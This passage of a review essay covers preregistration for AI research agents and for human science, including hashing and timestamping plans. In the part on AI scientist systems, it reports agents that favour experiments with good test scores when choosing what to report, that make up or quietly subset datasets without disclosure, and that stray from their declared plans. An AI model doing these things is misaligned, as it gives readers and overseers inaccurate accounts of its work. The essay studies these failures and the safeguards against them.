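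On all four questions, the findings leaned towards the assigned belief. On immigration, the average gap between the two personas' estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The personas differed far more than the human researchers did in statistical significance. A gap between the personas also appeared after Miao and colleagues removed any real relationship by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years.

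Several differences could explain why Alizadeh and colleagues saw so little movement. They compared one belief with a neutral prompt instead of with its opposite, used newer models, and averaged all the estimates in a run. Miao and colleagues looked at the single estimate the agent chose to report, and their agent had ten rounds in which it could respond to what it had found.

The logs show that agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on average in the first round, before they had seen any estimates. The gap between them then widened from round toround, and again when each agent picked its final model. Two agents with opposing views ran almost the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed its estimate to differences between countries and planned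 to adjust for them.

This is the best available evidence that making agents plan first would help, because the beliefs had little effect until the agents saw results. The evidence is indirect because the first-round figure averages ten models, and an agent that had to commit to one might choose it to suit its belief.

The plan would also have to be detailed. In another experiment, Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate the effect of the number of immigrants on a combined welfare score, so none could choose its own outcome or immigration measure. A similar gap remained. The agents could still choose the statistical method, the countries, the years, the control variables and how to construct them. A registry entry that listed only the hypothesis and the main variables would leave all these choices open.

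Reviewers had trouble seeing the bias in the finished analyses. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field each reviewed a sample of 40, and 31 of those analyses got a pass from at least two of them. The human reviewers often disagreed. Neither they nor the AI reviewer had a record of the other 99 models.

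### Comparing a finding with the alternatives

Miao and colleagues use agents to supply that missing record. Their method, Agentic Bootstrap, has agents with opposing and neutral views analyse the same data many times, logs every model, and discards those that fail a methodological review. The remaining models form a reference distribution, and the "m-value" shows how far out in it a reported result lies:

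m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower) and (share with a result as high or higher)

If 2% of the analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. The replay correction uses the same agent and prompt on different data, whereas the m-value is based on different analyses of the same data.

For the immigration question, 4,392 models passed review. The middle 95% of their results ranged from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been typical of the reference distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting. Some of the excess may instead have arisen because about 20% of the human analyses used types of model that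 the agents never tried.

The method costs only about $100 for the whole question, and a reader can use it on a paper that has no plan. But an unusual analysis can still be right. If most agents leave out an important control variable, the analysis that includes it will look extreme. A typical result can also be false, because a chance pattern in the data may show up under almost every reasonable model. Miao and colleagues therefore propose reporting the m-value alongside the p-value.

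### When the software does the selecting

Sometimes the selection happens in the software around the model. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, deciding whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen it in training.

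To check whether the systems trained on test data, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. A method that had not trained on this data should then have scored no higher than 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system had trained on it. When asked to pick four benchmarks from twenty, the systems tended to choose those with high existing scores or the first few on the list. They did not favour benchmarks on which their own methods did well. The researchers also found no sign that either system deliberately chose flattering metrics, although the order in which the task listed the metrics affected the choice.

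Both systems selected for favourable results at the end, when they scored their own experiments to decide which to report. The scoring step had access to the test results and systematically favoured experiments with good test scores, even when their training or validation results were weak. To fix this, the developer has to withhold the test results from the scoring step until the system has chosen what to report, rather than just instruct the model not to p-hack.

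Both systems also sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the ones supplied, without mentioning it in the paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with a registered plan, readers would need the logs to find out what the system did.

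### Does a stated plan bind an agent?

The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues gives the only figures here on plan-following in statistical analysis. In every run, the agent wrote a plan in a folder that also held the data. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run, and it estimated 53. Codex planned about 19 on average and estimated 18, but some runs departed far from their plans. Its plans ranged from 14 to 21 models, and the number it estimated ranged from 2 to 58. The human teams estimated about 1.8 times as many models as they had planned.

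These figures overstate how far Claude Code departed from its plans. Alizadeh and colleagues counted only combinations of outcomes and immigration measures as planned, but 90% of Claude Code's plans also included repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, which adds many models. The number of models also doesn't measure whether the agent kept to the planned exclusions or controls.

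Larger studies of plan-following cover other kinds of work. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix real software bugs. The runs covered four language models and eight plan settings. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The other settings removed the plan, dropped or added steps, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five actions as a reminder.

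The compliance score combines three measures, each with a maximum of 1: the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, the share in the right order, and a measure that falls when the agent adds unplanned kinds of activity. The score is the cube root of their product.

Compliance varied by model. Devstral-small usually followed the steps in order but added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but often left steps out or did them in the wrong order. Reminders reduced violations and helped agents fix more bugs. A poor plan was worse than none, and even sensible extra steps near the start could hurt performance if they didn't suit the model's usual way of working. Writing an analysis plan is also an extra step near the start, so it might hurt performance too.

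The overall score would be a bad way to judge compliance with a preregistration. An agent that does exactly the four steps, but reproduces the bug before finding the code, still scores 0.91. Looking at the data before writing the analysis plan is also a single mistake in the order, but it defeats the purpose of the plan.

Liu and colleagues studied plans that came from the developers. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own. They tested three models on web browsing, software repair and simulated household tasks. They counted a plan as kept only if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, but they allowed extra actions. Depending on the model and task, agents kept between 12% and 68% of their plans.

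Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full. In one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. Part of this drop is inevitable when a plan counts as followed only if every step is carried out, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. But a detailed analysis plan can easily contain more than ten decisions, and missing one may change the result.

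Oota and colleagues also built software that controls the order of execution, so that the agent cannot skip ahead. The success rate rose from 48% when the agent was only shown its plan to 92% with the software on the household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on software repair. These gains support enforcing plans in software, although the software enforces only the structure of a plan and not the quality of each step.

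Neither study involved statistical analysis, so agents might follow analysis plans more or less closely than these results suggest. A statistician can turn most of a plan into a finished script, which leaves the agent with only one step to follow. But while a failed test may alert a coding agent that it has strayed from its plan, an agent that strays from an analysis plan may just get a smaller p-value, with no sign that anything has gone wrong. Shin's forecasting agent departed from its assigned method while its score kept improving.

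### An experiment that would settle the question

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI agents to preregister their analyses or not. Ordinary use provides little comparison either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists preregistering the main comparison and disclosing every test among the steps that current systems most often omit.

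Some systems do require agents to state a plan before testing. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) requires an agent to state its test, metric, null value and expected direction before it writes any queries or sees any responses. The agent may then run exactly one test, and it must reuse the same plan whenever it returns to that hypothesis. An experiment could give a similar template to some agents and not to others.

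Four groups would separate the possible effects:

| Group | When the agent writes a plan | What it may run |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Never | Anything |
| Late plan | After it has access to the data | Anything |
| Early plan | Before it has access to the data | Anything |
| Enforced plan | Before it has access to the data | Only the planned code for the confirmatory test, with fixed code applying the decision rule |

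Half the agents in each group would receive a neutral request and half a request that favours one answer. Each run would use a new simulated dataset with either no effect or a known effect, so that the experimenters could count false positives and missed effects. The harness would log every analysis. In the early-plan group, the experimenters would record both the agent's own verdict and the verdict from applying its registered rule to its registered analysis. The difference would show how much a reader gains by checking the plan.

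Detecting a fall in the false-positive rate from 10% to 5%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 435 runs for each combination of group and request type. Four groups and two types of request would therefore need 3,480 runs on data with no effect. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per run, so these runs would cost just under $6,000.

If the early-plan group's own verdicts were wrong only about 5% of the time, even under the slanted request, registration would be enough. If only the enforced group came close to 5%, software would have to enforce the plan. The experimenters could also apply the replay correction to a sample of findings from the no-plan group. Letting agents search freely would look better if the corrected findings were as reliable as the enforced group's and included more of the real effects.

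## Did preregistration work for human researchers?

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on human researchers either. Nosek (2022) proposed one to the US National Science Foundation in *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports*, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The existing studies compare researchers who preregistered with others who didn't, or compare trials from before and after registration became mandatory.

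Such comparisons can overstate the effect of preregistration. Researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful in general. They may also preregister when testing claims that they or others doubt, and doubtful claims fail more often under any method.

### How often studies found what they predicted

The largest change appears in medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

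Registration and date coincide exactly in these trials, so no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one alternative explanation, that later trials more often compared new treatments with existing drugs, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. They could not rule out the effects of improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less to add, or of the institute's direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. They say their design can't establish the cause.

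Their best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the declared one. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, those 12 trials could have reported a success. Better care or weaker drugs can't explain this, because the comparison is between outcomes in the same trials, with the same drugs, patients and years. It doesn't prove that earlier researchers had switched outcomes, but 7 of the 30 earlier papers never specified a main outcome.

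The trials provide less evidence about when to register. By Kaplan and Irvin's dates, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many had probably started before they could register there, and Kaplan and Irvin checked only that registration came before publication.

In psychology, the widest gap involves registered reports. Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each paper and found support for it in 44% of registered reports, against 96% of a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Authors may well choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. A short formula gives a limit on how much that can explain. Let π be the share of hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects a true effect. If researchers run one fixed test per hypothesis at the 5% level and publish everything, then:

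share of significant results = π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05

If tests have 80% power, a common target, and just over half of the hypotheses are true, about 44% of the tests will find support. Doubtful hypotheses could therefore explain the 44% rate in registered reports. But even if every hypothesis were true, the rate would be only 80%, so the 96% in ordinary papers requires near-perfect power, selective publication, p-hacking or generous counting. Generous counting explains some of it, because Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support.

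Registered reports combine a fixed plan with a promise to publish null results. To isolate the plan, a later study left registered reports out. It matched 193 psychology studies that had won a preregistration prize or badge with 193 unregistered studies on similar topics from the same years. The success rates were almost identical. Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) and Toth and colleagues (2021), had mixed the two formats and found gaps of intermediate size:

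| Studies compared | Positive results with preregistration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials | 8% | 57% |
| Psychology, registered reports only (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, both formats (Toth and colleagues) | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, both formats (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, ordinary preregistration only, 193 matched pairs | 69% | 68% |

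The matched study counted results differently in its two groups, so it is weak evidence that the promise to publish accounts for the whole effect. In preregistered papers it counted only results that corresponded to a registered hypothesis, while in the others it counted every result, including minor ones, except checks and exploratory tests. Papers are usually built around their successful results, so including the minor ones probably lowered the unregistered papers' success rate and could have hidden a real difference between the groups.

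Parapsychologists tried a forerunner of registered reports long before psychologists did. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, recount that papers published this way contained fewer significant results than traditional articles. If psychic abilities don't exist, as most scientists believe, the hypotheses in both groups were equally false, so the difference can't be because one group tested more doubtful hypotheses. It could still be because that group's authors were more careful.

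### Results just over the significance threshold

Success rates depend heavily on how many hypotheses are true. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used a measure that depends much less on this. They checked whether results bunched just above the significance threshold, using 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals.

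Brodeur and colleagues worked with z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and p falls below 0.05 when z passes 1.96 in either direction. They took the results in a narrow band around that value, such as 1.46 to 2.46, and calculated the share above 1.96. If nobody selects results, the number of results should not jump at the threshold. A jump can mean that researchers adjusted their analyses until they crossed it, or that journals rejected papers that just missed it, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

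In economics, "preregistration" can mean only a brief entry in the American Economic Association's registry, where a detailed analysis plan is optional. Of the 83 preregistered papers in the sample, 44 had such a plan and 39 didn't. Registration alone made no detectable difference to the share of results just above the threshold for statistical significance, which was 2 percentage points lower in preregistered papers than in others (p = 0.449). Among preregistered papers, though, the share was about 10 points lower in those with a detailed plan. Publication bias also looked smaller in papers with a plan, where significant results were 1.38 times as likely as non-significant ones to be published, compared with 2.09 times in papers with only a registration.

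This is the most direct evidence that detail matters, but it is weaker than it first appears. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance and call it exploratory. The difference appeared at the 5% significance level but not at the 10% level. They also found no significant difference in bunching between papers with detailed plans and papers that had never registered. Detailed plans may have helped authors who would otherwise have done worse than average. Alternatively, registrations without detailed plans may have come disproportionately from authors who wanted to call their work preregistered without being constrained by a plan, which would make the papers with detailed plans look better by comparison.

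Rules requiring registration may achieve little if authors can satisfy them with an entry that is late or has little detail. The American Economic Association has required registration for field experiments submitted to its journals since January 2018, but only 35% of the results from those journals came from papers whose trial was registered before it ended. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that detailed plans might no longer be linked to credible results if journals made the plans compulsory, since reluctant authors would then write them too. They cite an unpublished 2015 study by Fang and Humphreys, which found that registration requirements at medical journals had no effect on the pattern of p-values near the significance thresholds.

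### Research quality

The preregistered and unregistered papers in the matched psychology study differed most clearly in design. Of the preregistered studies, 55% based their sample size on a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants are needed to detect an effect of a given size, compared with 23% of the unregistered studies. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the unregistered ones. The preregistered papers took no longer to get through review and appeared in more prominent journals.

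Writing a plan could plausibly cause this, because many preregistration forms include a question about how the researcher chose the sample size. But researchers who already care about sample size are more likely to preregister, and matching papers by topic and year doesn't control for that.

The evidence on registered reports is similarly uncertain. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a study that compared registered reports with matched ordinary articles and found that the registered reports were of higher quality overall. The results for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research were less clear, ranging from modestly better to slightly worse. Tim Errington, one of the study's lead authors, stressed that the formats were not randomly assigned, so any causal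 claim depends on how well the comparison articles were matched.

### Whether researchers kept to their plans

Audits that compare plans with papers avoid much of this difficulty because they check only whether the two agree. The best known, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

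Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that broke the guidelines. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Disclosed changes counted as correct, so these figures measure only concealed or careless changes.

Goldacre and colleagues then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

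A discrepancy doesn't necessarily indicate bias. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits, in which the median audit found a discrepancy on the primary outcome in 31% of trials. Eight of those audits also checked the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

Psychologists did no better. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, studied the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, between 2015 and 2017. They could compare only 27 of the 38 plans with the published studies, because the other 11 were too hard to identify with certainty or lacked basic details such as a statistical analysis. Of the 27 studies, 2 followed their plans completely, 1 disclosed all its deviations, and 24 had at least one deviation that the paper didn't fully disclose. The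 most common involved the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12).

Many of the deviations from preregistered plans were innocent. Researchers told Claesen and colleagues that reviewers had asked for changes, that the plan had contained a typing error, or that a step such as removing duplicate internet addresses was too routine to mention. One team mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80 and disclosed it.

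Larger and later audits found similar problems. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies left out at least one registered hypothesis. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found that papers departed from their plans mainly in how they collected data, which statistical models they used and which observations they excluded. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies in which 65% deviated from their plans without disclosing it, though between 2017 and 2020 the plans became more specific and researchers followed them more closely.

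The audits show that readers learn little from a preregistration badge unless someone has compared the plan with the paper. They don't show that preregistered papers are less trustworthy than others, because an unregistered paper has no plan from which to count departures.

The same problem appeared in research about preregistration itself. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in the social and behavioural sciences replicated well when laboratories used rigorous practices, including preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer and an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024) quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on Gelman's statistics blog. According to the notice, the paper misstated the hypotheses that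 the project was designed to test and asserted preregistration, although the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title had not been preregistered.

The retraction means that the paper claimed a protection from preregistration that its main conclusion did not have, and that peer review did not catch the false claim. It doesn't mean that the findings failed to replicate.

### Vague plans and unread registrations

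Some of these failures, such as vagueness, come from the limits of human time and attention, which software could relieve. Brodeur and colleagues give the example of a plan to measure "health outcomes" rather than the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the results in preregistered economics papers concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention.

People write vague plans partly because precision takes work. An AI research agent can write its complete analysis script in advance and test it on invented data with the same columns as the real data. A script that runs has to define every variable, exclusion and test, so a harness could reject any plan without a working script. Templates alone may also help. Claesen and colleagues collected 38 plans and had to set some aside, but none of those had used a template, while 7 of the 38 had.

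A plan with an exact script can still leave the hypothesis vague if the script tests forty precisely defined measures of health and the plan has no rule for deciding which results would support the hypothesis. An agent can also run fixed code and still describe its variables more broadly in the paper than in the plan. Claesen and colleagues found human researchers changing "racial prejudice" in the plan to "racial bias" in the paper, and such changes made plans harder to check.

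If developers reward agents for high adherence scores, the agents might write vaguer plans that commit them to very little. When Claesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether a study had deviated from its plan, they gave it the benefit of the doubt, so vaguer plans tended to look better. In the gambling studies, the checkers couldn't score 40.6% of the items because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, lacked information.

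Checking also takes people a long time. Each trial in the COMPare project took one to seven hours to assess, and more than one person read the documents. Few readers or reviewers will do that, but a harness can check a hash before every run. It can also print the result of every registered test, which would prevent the omissions that van den Akker and colleagues found in half of their studies. If the harness labels only output from frozen code "preregistered", and the paper takes its labels from the harness, an author can't mistakenly apply the word to an analysis chosen later.

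Software can't make anyone act on the problems it detects. Goldacre and colleagues did detailed checks for free, and the journals still declined to publish 35 of their 58 letters. If agents multiply the number of papers, automatic checks will send many more reports of problems to the same editors.

### Reputation

A researcher who breaks a public plan risks embarrassment or a retraction, but an agent has no career to damage and usually won't remember the episode in its next session. Vaccaro's argument that lying on a registration form is risky therefore holds only if a person bears the risk, and that person may not know what the agent did.

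The human record suggests that losing reputation as a deterrent may matter less than expected. The psychologists in Claesen and colleagues' sample had signed a disclosure form to earn their badges, and anyone could have looked up their plans, yet most left some deviations undisclosed. Reputation deters people only when they notice that they have deviated and expect someone to check.

A harness can block some deviations outright, which reduces the need for deterrence. But it doesn't control which plans are filed, which runs are published or what a journal is told, so a named person still has to be accountable for those choices. A register could help by linking every plan, including those that never led to a paper, to the person or organisation that launched the agent. Someone could still avoid accountability by spreading runs across several accounts.

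Readers have been able to treat preregistration as a partial sign of a careful researcher, because careful researchers are more likely to volunteer for it. If an agent's pipeline files a plan by default, careless users' studies will be preregistered too. Any part of the human results that came from the kind of people who preregister would then disappear, leaving only the effect of the plan itself. Nobody has measured that effect cleanly for ordinary preregistration.

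### The cost of a plan

Brodeur and colleagues note that a thorough plan takes a lot of time to write, because even a simple economics study involves many outcomes and choices about data. This is hardest on junior researchers and those without assistants. An agent can draft the same plan in minutes.

But the effort of writing a plan also limited how many a person could write. An agent can quickly file 200 precise plans for the same dataset, which makes it much easier to publish only the results of the plans that succeeded. Human registries rarely faced this problem at that scale.

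The effort of writing a preregistration may itself have improved studies. A psychologist who has to justify a sample size may realise that the study is too small and recruit more people. Whether a plan improves an agent's study in the same way depends on what the agent can change. An agent that runs experiments on language models can respond to a power calculation by buying more runs. An agent analysing old survey data can't add respondents. It can decline to run a test that has too little power, but the software would have to require that.

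### The wait for data

In a large trial, years pass between the plan and the results. One diabetes trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample was first funded in 2000, and its main results appeared in 2008. The delay keeps researchers from tailoring the plan to the data, but plans can also go wrong in that time, as participants drop out, staff make mistakes and new methods appear.

An agent that analyses an existing dataset may go from plan to result in a few minutes. Many accidental deviations from the plan should then disappear, since nobody has to recruit enough participants or remember what the team agreed years earlier. Reviewers will still ask for new analyses after they see the results, and some of their suggestions will be good. Those analyses won't be confirmatory, even if software labels them correctly.

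Preregistration by an agent with a finished dataset also lacks the credibility that came from waiting for data, unless a harness creates a waiting period. Even human researchers often register late when nothing stops them. Of the 83 economics papers that Brodeur and colleagues counted as preregistered, 29 were registered before the trial began. The other 54 were registered while the trial was running, when some data could already have been available.

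## What a hash and a timestamp can prove

An agent can finish a study minutes after writing its plan, so readers need better evidence than the researcher's word that the plan came first. A hash and a public timestamp provide part of that evidence by letting anyone verify that an exact plan existed by a certain time. On their own, they don't show that the analysis came later, that the researcher had no other plans, or that the agent hadn't already seen the data.

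### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, so anyone with the file can recompute it.

A preregistration needs a hash function with two properties:

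- **Collision resistance.** Nobody can find two different files with the same hash. Otherwise a researcher could write one plan predicting a rise in employment and another predicting a fall, publish the hash they share, and later reveal whichever plan matched the result.
- **One-wayness.** Nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Otherwise publishing the hash would amount to publishing the plan.

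Finding a SHA-256 collision by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. But cleverer attacks can break a hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function.

These properties allow a researcher to commit to a plan and reveal it later:

1. The researcher writes the plan and publishes only its hash.
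2. The agent runs the study.
3. The researcher publishes the plan. Readers hash it and compare the result with the hash from step 1.

The hash published in step 1 is the commitment. It keeps the plan secret from competitors, but the researcher can't switch to a different plan afterwards.

The same method works for other things a researcher might be tempted to change. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 was more likely to adopt a false answer when it arrived as a tool's output. In two of the three studies, Bronder committed to secret seeds, the numbers a program starts from to generate its random choices, and revealed them after the run.

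A hash can't hide a plan that is short enough to guess. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* is a small program that lets evaluators commit to a pass mark before they test a language model. If the whole plan is "accuracy of at least 85.0%", there are only 1,001 possible pass marks from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.1, so a rival could hash every version and find the match in under a second.

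To prevent this, the researcher adds a salt, a long random string, before hashing:

commitment = hash(salt + plan)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so even someone who knows that the plan is one of two candidates can't feasibly guess the salt to find out which was hashed. The researcher keeps the salt secret and later publishes it with the plan. A researcher who loses the salt can't prove what the commitment contained. A plan that is public from the start doesn't need a salt.

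### Chained logs

Hashes can also protect a record that keeps growing. In a chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewords entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 4.

But whoever holds the whole log can recompute entry 4, then entry 5, and so on to the end, which takes a computer almost no time. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still link correctly. A chain therefore protects against tampering by the log's owner only if somebody else has kept a copy of the latest hash.

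Git, the version-control system that most of these projects use, has the same weakness. Each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the files and the previous commit's identifier. But the commit's date comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. A repository's owner can rebuild its history with different plans and dates. This changes the identifiers, but only someone who kept the old ones will notice.

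### Tying a hash to a date

A third party therefore has to vouch for the date. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, a timestamp authority signs the hash together with the current time. This takes seconds, but readers have to trust the authority's clock and the security of its signing key.

OpenTimestamps, a free service, relies on Bitcoin's public ledger instead. A "calendar" server collects hashes from many users, hashes them together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. It puts that hash into a Bitcoin transaction. Each user gets a proof listing the other hashes needed to retrace the path from their file to the transaction. With a million files, the path has about 20 steps. Once the transaction is in a block, nobody can backdate it without rewriting the ledger.

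*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) used both methods and sent each OpenTimestamps hash to three calendars. By the time of the report, 71 of its 76 proofs had reached a Bitcoin block. Before a proof reaches a block, the only evidence that someone submitted the hash is the calendar's own record.

| Evidence of the date | When it is available | Who could falsify it |
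|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Immediately | The repository's owner |
| Signed timestamp | Within seconds | The authority, or anyone who steals its key |
| OpenTimestamps | Usually within a few hours | Only someone able to rewrite Bitcoin's ledger |
| Public registry | On submission | The registry's staff |

Bitcoin's dates are approximate, because the people who add blocks set the times and the network accepts errors of up to about two hours. A timestamp also doesn't show who wrote a file, since anyone can submit any hash.

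### How the prereg tool works

*prereg*, an open-source tool whose version 0.7.0 came out in November 2026, combines several of these methods. The researcher or agent fills in a plan under OSF's standard headings and commits it to git. The freeze command then does four things:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole plan.
2. It saves a record of the hash, the git commit, the time and how much anyone has seen of the results.
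3. It makes the plan read-only and stops git from converting the file's line endings, an invisible change that would alter the hash.
4. It sends the hash to OpenTimestamps.

Users can't skip the last step. If the computer is offline, the freeze still succeeds, but every later check reports that the timestamp is missing. The same command can also freeze files the plan depends on, such as the analysis settings. Any later change to the plan goes in a separate amendment file.

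After the freeze, the researcher keeps a chained log. Each entry has a time, a note and one of four labels: nothing run, no results seen, results not opened, or results seen. The first entry contains the plan's hash, and each later entry contains the previous entry's hash.

According to the tool's documentation, the chain alone doesn't show whether its last entry is missing, so the tool stores the number of entries and the last hash in a separate file. If someone deletes the last entry and edits that file to match, the log will still pass the ordinary check. If the longer log is already in git, an optional check can block the change, and the deleted entry will remain in the git history. But the owner can rewrite that history too.

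Timestamping the log wouldn't solve this problem, because the owner could delete the entry along with its timestamp proof, and the remaining timestamps can't prove that no other entries existed.

The plan itself is much better protected. If its hash is in a Bitcoin block, that exact plan existed no later than the block, even if the researcher and the agent are both dishonest. An owner can edit both the plan and its freeze record so that the files pass the ordinary check, but the edited plan has a new hash, and nobody can get an old Bitcoin date for it.

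A hash check can be stricter than readers need, because any edit to a file makes it fail. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding assistants' manner changes over long sessions, lists the hashes of 15 preregistration documents. For anonymous review, the researchers replaced the author line in six of the documents, and those copies failed the check. The originals all pass, but a reviewer with only the redacted copies couldn't tell from the hashes whether anything else had changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving their names out of the plan.

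A hash mismatch shows that something changed, but a person still has to judge whether the change matters, because repairs cause mismatches too. In the series of experiments reported in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), one frozen analysis script wouldn't start until the researchers repaired a line. Its hash then no longer matched, and they published a list of the differences.

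### Whether the plan came before the run

Suppose a researcher freezes a plan at 14:00, the agent finishes at 14:15, and the Bitcoin timestamp arrives at 16:12. The timestamp proves only that the plan existed by 16:12. A dishonest researcher could get a proof that looks the same by running the agent first, then writing a plan at 15:00 to match the results, with the computer's clock set back an hour.

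A faster timestamp alone can't show that the plan came before the results, because it gives only the latest time at which someone could have written the plan. If an authority signs the hash at 14:01, the plan existed by then, but the agent might already have run at 13:00. To establish the order, readers also need the earliest time at which the agent could have produced the results.

Several recent AI papers show how hard it is to prove that a plan came first. Of the 15 documents in the study by Ding and colleagues, 13 carry lock dates between 23 and 29 April 2026, and the other two are dated drafts awaiting signature. The researchers say that the hashes establish the documents' integrity, while the lock dates are the evidence that the plans came first. Those dates are text inside the documents, and a document with a false date would still have a valid hash.

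*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether two agents running the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. The paper relies on its repository's history to date its plan, and acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than an external registration. All 30,820 tasks ran in about four hours on a single day, so backdating a plan by less than a day could have made it appear to precede the results even if it was written after them.

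*What Does a Harness Repair?* has the same weakness in its first three studies, whose freeze times appear only in a private repository. The fourth study's plan was registered on OSF, which recorded the time independently. The researchers still had to treat all of that study's results as descriptive, because they hadn't committed a required list of hashes before the replication stage began. They classified this as a deviation only after they knew the results.

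Another study by Bronder, *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), comes closer to linking the run to the plan. In it, a language model plays a text adventure and has to say whether it has completed its quest. For one series of games, Bronder committed the decision rules at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026 and launched the run 18 seconds later. The short gap isn't a problem in itself, since the rules still came before the data.

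The run's log is evidence that the decision rules were written before the run. In it, the software recorded the hash of the git commit it was using and noted that there were no uncommitted changes. The hash covers the decision rules, so nobody could have logged it before the rules existed. Bronder discloses that a smaller experiment in the same series had uncommitted changes at launch, so its hash doesn't fully describe the files in use.

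A dishonest researcher could forge the order by keeping the genuine output of an earlier run and changing the identifier and times in the log. Bronder's argument that forgery would mean fabricating hours of model output, totaling millions of tokens, therefore seems too strong. Bronder acknowledges that authors control their own commit times, and plans to add cryptographic timestamps and third-party registration in the next series.

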